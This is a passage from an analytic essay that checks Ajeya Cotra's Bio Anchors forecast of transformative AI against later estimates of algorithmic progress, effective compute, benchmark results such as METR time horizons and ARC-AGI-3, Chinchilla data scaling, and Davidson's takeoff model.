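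Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". She expected many readers to want a different value for the rate, and some to think she should have adjusted it in the other direction.

Hernandez and Brown also thought the ImageNet figure probably understated progress on the capabilities that attracted the most investment. Their paper provides evidence from machine translation, where the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and nearly every later language model, matched a three-year-old system with 61 times less computation. At that rate, the computation required halved every six months. The paper also reports an eightfold reduction in one year for the game of Go and a fivefold reduction in two months for Dota, though each of those came from a single research group over a short period.

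Hernandez and Brown also argued more generally that a measurement like theirs can start only once somebody has reached the result, so it misses whatever made the result possible. For example, nobody knows how much computation the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet. The two guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to AlphaGo's level at Go could have taken 1,000 or more times as much computation as AlphaGo. If this holds generally, the computation needed for a task falls fastest before anyone has managed it, and nobody has yet achieved TAI.

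### Faster rates for language models

Cotra was forecasting a field that came to consist mostly of language models, and in 2020 hardly anyone had measured their efficiency over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did so with 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They collected each model's score at predicting the next word in standard collections of text, and fitted a formula for the error that remains:

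Error = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years since a base year. Without the two terms in e, the formula is an ordinary scaling law, which describes how error falls as models and training text grow. The added terms make each parameter and each word of text count for more every year. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year through better methods alone.

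The best fit gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or a 2.7-fold gain a year. Ho and colleagues also calculate a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, or threefold a year, which is the figure people usually quote. They still attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to larger models and more data, so they agree with Cotra that computation was the main driver.

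The 22,000-fold figure comes from extending the trend over nine years, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused an improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a much wider interval based on updated data, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. It also reports an objection from Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false, and he argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. If that means dividing the exponential rate by nine, threefold a year becomes about 1.13-fold, and Cotra's rate would have been too fast. But the formula could also underestimate the rate, and Whitfill's own later estimate with two co-authors is also threefold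 a year.

The method of measurement mattered at least as much as Cotra's choice of field. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu applied a similar statistical approach to image recognition and found a halving time of about nine months, close to the result for language. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes the difference from Hernandez and Brown's result to the way they picked a single target. Early methods can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so later methods don't look much better. If the target is very hard, early methods might need an almost unlimited amount, and nearly all the progress then appears to come from later methods.

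*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also argues that Cotra's number was too low because AlexNet's score is easy to reach. That may be only part of the reason. Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement with a much harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of the ResNet-50 network, and got a halving time of 17 months instead of 16.

### Estimates from recent models

Language models improved so quickly after 2023 that they scored close to the maximum on one test after another, which makes it hard to follow a trend on any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be roughly compared through other models that share tests with each of them. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. This is a simplification, because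 some models are better at programming and others at interpreting images, but the number predicts most test scores reasonably well.

To separate methods from computation, they used

C = k × ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is the training compute and b is the quality of the methods. The value of k comes from Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe, so the differences between the sizes show what computation does by itself. The average k is 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Raising C by that much through computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much of it, so methods improved sixfold a year.

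This estimate depends heavily on k. The first generation of Llama gives an estimate of fivefold a year, the second fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. The researchers trust the Llama 3.1 figure least but found no good reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

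The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its Technical Governance Team took models from 2023 to 2025, found those that reached a given level of capability with the least computation so far, and drew a line through them. The slope implies that the computation needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including the gains from training after pretraining.

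Each such line runs through only a handful of models, so chance has a large effect. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Treated as a monthly trend, that would be a 5^12 improvement a year, or more than 200-million-fold. But a difference between two companies' models doesn't show how fast the whole field improves.

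"Catch-up" also describes something narrower than what Bio Anchors needs. A developer that repeats another's achievement knows it can be done, and can often train its model on the output of the earlier one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. The first transformative model can't be trained this way because there won't be a better model to learn from.

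One comparison starts from the same point as Cotra's forecast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open model released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Epoch AI infers from how MMLU scores rise with compute that methods improved two- to fivefold a year. This estimate too could include gains from distillation, but it doesn't depend on a trend that started in 2012 or on differences between companies.

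Several estimates cluster around threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists the result for pretraining alongside a fourfold figure from Amodei and a threefold figure that researchers derived from falling prices. The three figures are not measurements of the same quantity, because Amodei's is a guess and falling prices reflect the cost of running models as well as the cost of training them.

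Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Epoch acknowledges that tenfold is hard to believe, because at that rate DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs don't differ enough to make that plausible.

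### What the gains consist of

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify individual improvements in methods and add up their effects, using experiments that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. They took a small modern transformer, undid one design change at a time, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language processing before 2017. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, reduced the computation needed about eightfold. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 22-fold, so the effects of some changes evidently overlap. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total to 76-fold, compared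 with the 22,000-fold saving implied by the trend for language models.

The gap shrinks for larger models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about eightfold at a modest level of accuracy and 29-fold at a stricter one that takes more computation to reach. Extending these curves to the computation that notable models used in 2023, around 1e22 FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The move to transformers accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. All the other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6.

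This is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. But if the result holds, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas comes from two ideas whose benefits grow as developers use more computation. A small developer with a fixed budget would see far less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold in a decade at 1e16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they give for hardware over ten years.

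The measured rate also depends on the baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger models that all use the same efficient variant of the transformer. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Bio Anchors starts from 2020, when GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the 352-fold gain doesn't count here. The remaining gains are 3.7-fold and 2.6-fold, which multiply to at most about tenfold by 2023, since GPT-3 already had some of the smaller changes. Over three years, that is again a little over twofold a year. This count excludes most of the gains from better data and all gains made after pretraining. Cotra's rate would have given 2.3-fold over the same three years, so it was too slow even by this restrictive count.

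### The error over six years

Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years implies about a fivefold reduction in the compute needed from 2020 to 2026 (0.7 orders of magnitude). The 16-month halving time in her main source implies a 23-fold reduction (1.4 orders of magnitude), and a rate of threefold a year implies about a 730-fold reduction (2.9 orders of magnitude).

Her decision to slow the rate therefore accounts for about 0.6 orders of magnitude of her error, and her choice of source for about 1.5. Her forecast would have been more than 30-fold too low even if she had copied the 16-month figure unchanged, so excessive caution, which readers sometimes blame, explains only the smaller part of the error. The later estimate for image recognition, a halving time of nine months, gives about a 250-fold improvement over six years. Measuring the same field differently therefore accounts for about one of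 the 1.5 orders of magnitude, and moving to language models for roughly half of one.

Cotra could not have used the statistical studies of image recognition and language, which came out in 2022 and 2024, but the paper she was using already reported the saving in machine translation. At 61-fold every three years, that saving would have reached about 3,700-fold by 2026. The figure compares only two models, so she had reason to trust it less than a seven-year series. Still, her distribution for training requirements spans 22 orders of magnitude, while she gave algorithmic progress one central rate with hardly any room for error.

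### Effective compute in 2025

Bio Anchors projected that the largest training run in 2025 would use 4e26 FLOP. At Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, methods would become four times as efficient over the five years from 2020, so that run would have an effective compute of 1.6e27 FLOP in 2020 terms. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP. If efficiency instead tripled every year, it grew 243-fold over the same period, and Grok 4's effective compute was about 1.2e29 FLOP.

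The resulting figure for effective compute in mid-2025 is 76 times the projection. Physical compute accounts for a factor of 1.25 and algorithmic progress for a factor of 61. Bio Anchors projects that effective compute will grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025 through higher spending, cheaper chips and better methods. Growing 76-fold at that rate would take nearly five years, so effective compute in mid-2025 was roughly what Cotra's figures give for 2030.

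The lead depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly gain | Basis | Gain over five years | Effective compute in 2025 | Years ahead of Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years | 4 | 2e27 | 0.2 |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown | 13 | 7e27 | 1.6 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 41 | 2e28 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 243 | 1.2e29 | 4.8 |
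| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 7,800 | 3.9e30 | 8.7 |
| 10-fold | best guess of Epoch AI | 100,000 | 5e31 | 11.5 |

The bottom rows probably overstate the lead. They apply rates drawn largely from recent models to the whole period since 2020. Epoch AI thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, as developers put more effort into the later stages of training. The calculation also assumes that xAI's methods were as good as any other developer's, which some observers doubt. A smaller run with better methods could have had more effective compute than Grok 4.

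MIRI's range leads to odd results. At 16-fold a year, effective compute in 2025 would be about 5e32 FLOP, and at 60-fold, 4e35. The higher figure is more than ten times the median requirement of the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra considered the most likely. Taken literally, it implies better than even odds that somebody could already have afforded to train a transformative model in 2025. Either the compute savings from catching up to an existing model don't apply to the first model of its kind, or the true requirement is much higher than Cotra thought. The calculation can't show which, but the difference between catching up and going first is reason enough not to use MIRI's rate in her model.

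### Better data and later training

Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same photographs, so their figure can't include gains from better training data. Studies of language models do include those gains, because the models' developers chose their own training text. Ho and colleagues noted in 2024 that their method cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters call all progress not explained by computation "algorithmic progress", and that this is misleading because most of it comes from data.

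*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 essay from Dwarkesh Podcast, gives him some experimental support. It compares improvements in model design from GPT-2 to the recent open model OLMo-2 with improvements in data over roughly the same period. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, researchers could use the whole web and train a separate program to pick out the pages that improve a model most. On what the essay calls a naive reading, better data explains most of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2024.

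Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. Epoch AI finds that neither data nor larger scale fully accounts for the measured rates of algorithmic progress. But it favours data as the explanation for the past year, when models kept improving though training compute hardly grew, because gains that depend on scale would have contributed little.

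The source of the reduction in training compute doesn't matter for scoring Cotra's forecast, because Bio Anchors estimates the FLOP needed to train a model, and better training text lowers that number just as a better network does. The source matters more for the years ahead, because gains that depend on scale will slow when spending does. Physical compute and algorithmic progress are therefore not independent, although Bio Anchors multiplies them as if they were.

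Progress from methods applied after pretraining is even harder to measure. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that training early reasoning models to work through problems at length before answering improved their scores on science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. These models cost much more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training. Bio Anchors counts only the cost of training, and by that measure the gain is real, but nobody has enough public data to estimate a yearly trend.

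### Whether the savings carry over

Cotra slowed the rate mainly because progress on a narrow test may not carry over to a transformative model, and that concern applies to every estimate above. Developers know the popular tests and tune their models to them. Epoch AI thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because better scores usually come with at least some improvement elsewhere. In 2025 Ho and colleagues found that their combined score closely tracks (R² = 0.85) the METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. So the gains aren't confined to any one exam, although METR's tasks, like the tests, have clear measures of success.

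Some of Cotra's other worries look weaker than they did in 2020. She feared that vision, language and movement might each need separate advances, but the transformer, designed for translation, spread to vision. Hernandez and Brown had guessed that most of the techniques behind their 44-fold reduction in training compute would work on many kinds of task. They acknowledged that these techniques might do little for reasoning, but developers found new ones for it.

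Nobody can measure how well the rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition carries over to transformative models until someone has trained one. Epoch AI's later forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach interactive model*, has one input for the rate in image recognition and a separate "domain transfer multiplier" for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative models might be. Readers can therefore accept the measurements and still disagree about the multiplier.

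By lengthening the halving time from 16 months to 30, Cotra assumed that about 53% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, would carry over. Applying that percentage to a measured rate of threefold a year gives 1.8-fold, which would put the world about two years ahead of her schedule in 2025 instead of nearly five. Applying it to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year gives 3.4-fold. Her original 1.3-fold would fit a measured rate of threefold only if a quarter of the progress carried over.

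## Tests of what AI systems can do

Effective compute matters to these forecasts because it should produce more capable AI, and tests of finished models can show whether it does. But Bio Anchors made almost no forecasts about near-term capabilities, as Cotra acknowledged in 2022. She had based its estimates on the amount of computation in brains, and she was unsure what that implied about the next few years. For example, an AI model might use as much computation as a mouse's brain, but nobody knows how well mice could program if people had bred them for it for thousands of years.

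Bio Anchors gave TAI little chance of arriving by 2026. As of October 2026 it had not arrived, and there was no sign of a tenfold jump in economic growth. This is little evidence for the forecast, because someone who expected TAI in 2032 would also have been right about 2026. Test results are more useful for checking some of the model's assumptions.

### Long tasks and hard mathematics

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then has an AI agent attempt them repeatedly and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as the human time rises. The METR time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which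 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is the time a person would need, and the model may take much less or much more.

The first four values in the table below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), a revised version of the measurement. The fifth comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

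| Model | Date | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 270-fold in the three years from the first row to the last, so it doubled about every four and a half months. In METR's January table, the doubling time is 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

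The individual values are less precise than they look. The revision raised Claude Opus 4.5's value from 290 minutes to 320, and in March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The larger problem is that the current suite has too few tasks that are hard enough for the best models, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires enough tasks that the model fails. With only a handful of sufficiently long tasks, one or two results can move the estimate by hours. Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon could be 16 hours or several times that.

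Longer tasks would solve only part of this. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long work requires collaboration. None of the tasks involves interacting with a person either. If a model had a three-year time horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give.

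These doubts matter because forecasters now rely on the trend. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defends a straight line on METR's graph as a good starting point for a forecast. METR thinks there is a good argument that the line will eventually bend upwards, because AI that could do everything people do would have an infinite horizon. It also warns that the group's forecast is highly sensitive to how sharply the line bends, and there is little data on that.

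Scores on mathematics tests neared the maximum even faster. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check, and the hardest, in Tier 4, are at research level. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the corrected tier. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but corrections on this scale can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

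Neither test includes a way to convert its scores into the units Bio Anchors uses. A model that solves every problem in Tier 4 might be close to transformative, or it might still need a million times more training compute, and the draft doesn't help determine which.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

The time horizon on METR's graph describes what a finished model can do. It does not measure the biggest uncertainty in Cotra's draft, effective horizon length, which describes training.

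Cotra used customer service to show how far a task's length can differ from its effective horizon length. A call might last a few minutes, but she expected the effective horizon to be substantially shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that after almost every word. The right reply also usually depends on what the customer has just said.

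METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. One task in its original suite is to speed up a program by moving work onto a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. A model that completes half of all tasks of that length has a METR time horizon of eight hours, even if nearly all its training consisted of predicting the next word.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander uses METR's results to judge Cotra's anchors. He rules out the "seconds" anchor because AI models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. He also doubts that TAI will need a horizon of years, because people can split most projects into shorter tasks, and a chain of employees who each stay less than a year can still do valuable work. AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need horizons of a few weeks to a few months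 before it could seriously speed up its own development. Alexander concludes that if this guess is right, all three of Cotra's horizon lengths were off by at least a factor of ten.

This argument mixes up the two measures. Under the short-horizon anchor, a brain-sized model could learn to transform the economy from feedback that arrives within seconds or minutes, but the tasks it then does can last much longer. A model with a METR time horizon of 12 hours is therefore no evidence against the anchor, and is slight evidence for it if the model learned mostly from short feedback. It would count against the anchor if developers reached the compute it calls for and still had no transformative model. That hasn't been tested yet, because the anchor's median is 1e31 FLOP, about 80 times Grok 4's effective compute, assuming threefold yearly progress in methods.

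Alexander has a stronger case that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast would barely change if only the medium-horizon anchor remained. But the choice of horizon matters more than he claims. He says it hardly matters over the twelve orders of magnitude the model has to cover, yet the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Closing that gap takes about 18 years at the growth Bio Anchors projects for the years after 2025, or six years if physical compute grows fivefold and methods improve threefold each year. If growth stays that fast, the horizon matters less than Cotra thought, but six years is still a large difference in a forecast of this kind.

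### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Alexander dates a bend in METR's trend to around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning that gives feedback only at the end of each attempt. That sounds like the long-horizon training Cotra expected to be very expensive, but it has had surprisingly little effect on the average.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of text, with one piece of feedback per token, then spends the same amount of computation on reinforcement learning, with one piece of feedback per 10,000-token attempt. If each token takes the same amount of computation in both stages, the second stage provides only a billion pieces of feedback. The model has then processed 20 trillion tokens for about 10 trillion pieces of feedback. The effective horizon length has only doubled, from one token per piece of feedback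 to about two, even though each attempt is 10,000 times longer than a single prediction.

Cotra anticipated this in a toy example. A simulated creature has to learn how to control a complicated body and which way to walk. It gets feedback on its control at every step, but feedback on its direction only after 10,000 steps. Choosing a direction is simple, so learning it takes few examples. If one example in a thousand has the 10,000-step delay, the effective horizon is about 11 steps.

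She also described the opposite view, that some fixed share of training must consist of very long attempts, such as learning a new profession over months or years. If 1% of the examples each took a subjective year, the effective horizon would be at least 3.7 days, well into the medium range. Developers haven't publicly reported training on year-long attempts, so nobody knows whether TAI will need any.

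Models with short effective horizons learned to complete tasks that take people many hours. Skills from short tasks carried over to longer ones sooner than Cotra had expected, which justifies moving some weight from the long-horizon anchor to the shorter-horizon ones.

It isn't safe to assume that all the progress on these tests carries over to other work, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. Programs can do this in software and mathematics, the fields that METR's suite and FrontierMath draw on. A model that runs a company or chooses research projects gets slower and more ambiguous feedback, and these tests contain no such work.

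### Learning an unfamiliar game

Cotra's case for long horizons rested on a prediction that developers would find no cheap way to train models that pick up new skills as fast as people do. In 2020 she knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person even a few minutes to learn. GPT-3 could continue a pattern after seeing a few examples, but Cotra gave little weight to this because most people could do those tasks in under a minute from the description alone.

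Two years later, Cotra judged that the prediction had held. She disagreed with people who cited EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each, as evidence that machines could now learn as efficiently as people. The system spent those hours learning basic facts, such as that the paddle moves left and right, which a person would grasp within a minute. She said she would be more impressed by a model that trained on a range of video games and then learned a new one reasonably well in a few hours.

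ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that test. It consists of small interactive environments, much like puzzle games, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper as revised in April. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

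A harness is the software around a model that shows it the state of the game and passes on its moves. The standard harness works the same way for every developer's models, so the foundation uses its score for comparisons. The other includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can draw on while it plays. Both scores date from the same day, so the difference between them comes from the harness rather than from progress over time. It shows that, at least for this model, much of the difficulty is in keeping track of what has happened so far. Unlike a person, who still knows a game a week after learning it, a model with fixed parameters keeps what it learns only in its context or notes.

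Cotra's prediction was right until at least the spring of 2026. Her worked example estimated that training a model to learn new video games would take 2e25 FLOP with 2020 methods, and GPT-4's training in 2022 was already on that scale. Four years later, the best models still failed nearly every environment in ARC-AGI-3. This is an imperfect test of her figure, because she was estimating the compute for a model trained for this purpose. But general-purpose models clearly didn't acquire the skill as a by-product of training on that scale. By the time GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, the largest known training run had used about 6,000 times her estimate in effective compute.

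The September result makes the prediction harder to defend but does not quite refute it. The environments are small, and learning one is far easier than learning a profession. Developers can also train models on similar puzzles, which would make a new environment more familiar to the model than to a person seeing the test for the first time. Cotra was mainly concerned with skills that take people months to learn, and no widely used test measures those.

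### How much data a larger model needs

Another of Cotra's assumptions could be tested much more directly. Bio Anchors assumes that the amount of training data a model needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, which means a power of about 1. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and it outperformed a model four times its size.

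Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the relation in three ways. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by researchers at Epoch AI, found that the third estimate disagreed with the other two and fitted the data badly. The estimate's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the team had probably run fewer than 500. The replication traced the problem to a calculation that stopped too early and to rounded figures in the published paper. With those corrected, the third method agreed with the other two, so the original result held.

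The error in Cotra's formula is small for models of the sizes common in 2022. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 8e11 pieces of data, a little over half what Chinchilla used. For her brain-sized model with 3e14 parameters, it gives 6.5e14, while Chinchilla's ratio of 20 pieces of data per parameter gives 6e15, about nine times as much. Using that ratio would raise the compute requirements of the three neural network anchors by the same factor.

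This discovery makes TAI look further away in one part of Cotra's forecasting model and closer in another. She set the size of the AI model by comparison with the brain, and if that size is right, training it takes nine times the compute she estimated. A 76-fold lead in effective compute then shrinks to about eightfold for those anchors. But a developer aiming for a given level of performance can now reach it with less compute by training a smaller model on more text, and measurements of algorithmic progress already count this reduction.

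The second reading seems closer to how developers work. They have no reason to train a brain-sized network if a smaller one is good enough, and they often train small models on even more text than Chinchilla's rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. Even so, the power of 0.8 was wrong, and within Cotra's framework the error made TAI look too close, whereas most of her other errors made it look too distant.

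### Removing the requirements that have failed

The low end of Cotra's distribution can also be checked. If methods improved threefold a year, Grok 4 had an effective compute of about 1.2e29 FLOP in 2025. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so the probability that Bio Anchors placed below 1.2e29 FLOP was misplaced and has to move to higher levels of compute.

Roughly 8% of Cotra's distribution lay below the level of effective compute that xAI reached with Grok 4 in 2025. The draft doesn't state this figure, but it can be inferred from the timeline, because the chance of TAI by a given year is the share of compute requirements that developers can meet by then. Grok 4's effective compute is about what Cotra's assumptions give for 2030, and Epoch AI reads her curve as giving about an 8% chance of TAI by that year. The figure is approximate, partly because Cotra set slightly different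 rates of algorithmic progress for different anchors.

The lifetime anchor accounts for at least 2.5 of those eight percentage points, because its weight is 5% and its median of 1e28 FLOP is below the cut. Most of the rest must come from the lower end of the short-horizon anchor. Scaling up what remains so that it adds to 100% again gives roughly these weights:

| Anchor | Weight in 2020 | Weight after the cut |
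|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | under 3% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 16% to 19% |
| Genome | 10% | about 11% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | about 32% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | about 16% |
| Evolution | 10% | about 11% |
| None of the six | 10% | about 11% |

Only the lifetime anchor is in serious trouble, and Cotra never believed in it much. The other five survive almost intact.

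The cut also raises the median requirement, because the new median is at the old 54th percentile. Around 2050, Cotra's curve rises about 1.5 percentage points a year while effective compute grows about 1.8-fold a year, so the four-point shift corresponds to roughly a fivefold increase in the requirement. That reduces the 76-fold lead in effective compute to about 15-fold.

Faster algorithmic progress would rule out more of the distribution, but it would raise effective compute by more than it raised the median requirement. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, effective compute in 2025 was about 5e31 FLOP, a level Bio Anchors projected for around 2036, when it gives TAI about a 15% chance. Removing that 15% from the distribution raises the median requirement about 20-fold, while effective compute is some 30,000 times what Cotra projected for 2025.

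There are two reasons not to remove the full 8%. First, her distribution is over the least computation needed to train a transformative model, given the right data and environments and a few years to work on the design. One large run that learned mainly from text and checkable problems doesn't prove that a better-designed run of the same size would have failed. Second, economic effects take time. Even the draft's fast scenarios allow a couple of years between training a model and a jump in growth, and Grok 4 was only 15 months old in October 2026. Still, nobody seriously claims that it could transform the economy if companies used it more.

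Cotra's 2020 "efficient markets" correction went further in one respect, because it also reduced the probability of requirements up to 10,000 times AlphaStar's training compute. Applied to Grok 4, the same rule would reduce the probability of requirements up to about 1e33 FLOP and roughly double the total probability removed. But the argument depended on companies not spending much, and by 2026 they were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. Their spending no longer suggests that a transformative model is far out of reach, so there is little basis for the extra reduction.

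A much larger share of the distribution will soon be testable. If physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the largest training run will pass the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP in early 2027. Chinchilla's rule implies that a brain-sized model needs nine times as much training data, and the largest run would pass that higher requirement around the end of 2027.

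## Observations of automation, and the forecast of takeoff speed

In Bio Anchors, AI has no effect on chips, algorithms or budgets until it can transform the economy. Tom Davidson thought this left out much of what would happen in the last years before full automation, because AI would already be doing part of the research that improves AI. His takeoff model keeps Cotra's training requirement and adds partial automation. It therefore also forecasts what should happen before full automation, and by late 2026 companies and researchers had published some measurements to compare with those forecasts.

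### From effective compute to automated tasks

At each short time step, the takeoff model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Open Philanthropy's published summary of Davidson's report gives his best-guess scenario, in which AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP and all of them at 1e36 FLOP. The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between these two amounts, which is 10,000.

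Automation then raises output in ordinary goods and services, in hardware research and in software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, an online account of the mathematics, gives each of the three its own production function, a formula for calculating output from labour, capital and computing.

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can concentrate on the other half, with twice as many workers on each task, so output doubles as long as AI keeps pace on its own half. If AI workers are far more numerous than the people they replaced, output rises further, but the tasks that still need people hold it back. For a share x of tasks, Davidson's best guess puts the gain between

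1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

so automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. The exponent of 3 depends on how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another, and Davidson had only weakly relevant evidence for it. The full model also includes machinery that neither people nor AI can stand in for. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no new machinery would raise economic output about sixfold and hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the computing power needed for experiments plays the part of machinery.

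More research then produces better chips and algorithms, with diminishing or increasing returns. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and that each doubling of cumulative software research yields 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

In Davidson's model, investment accelerates at "wake-up", when investors and governments see AI's potential and start spending as fast as they can. Davidson placed wake-up at the point where AI could do 6% of tasks, although a footnote in the same summary gives 3%. After wake-up, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples every year until it reaches a cap, and worldwide spending on AI computation doubles about every three years. Labour in software research grows 25% a year instead of 20%, and labour and capital in hardware research grow 17%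 instead of 4%.

### A median of three years

Davidson first estimated how long it would take to cross the gap without AI's help. Human investment alone would raise effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year on average, so four orders of magnitude would take eight years. The full model adds delays and bottlenecks, which lengthen this to 12 years. AI's contribution then shortens it to about five years.

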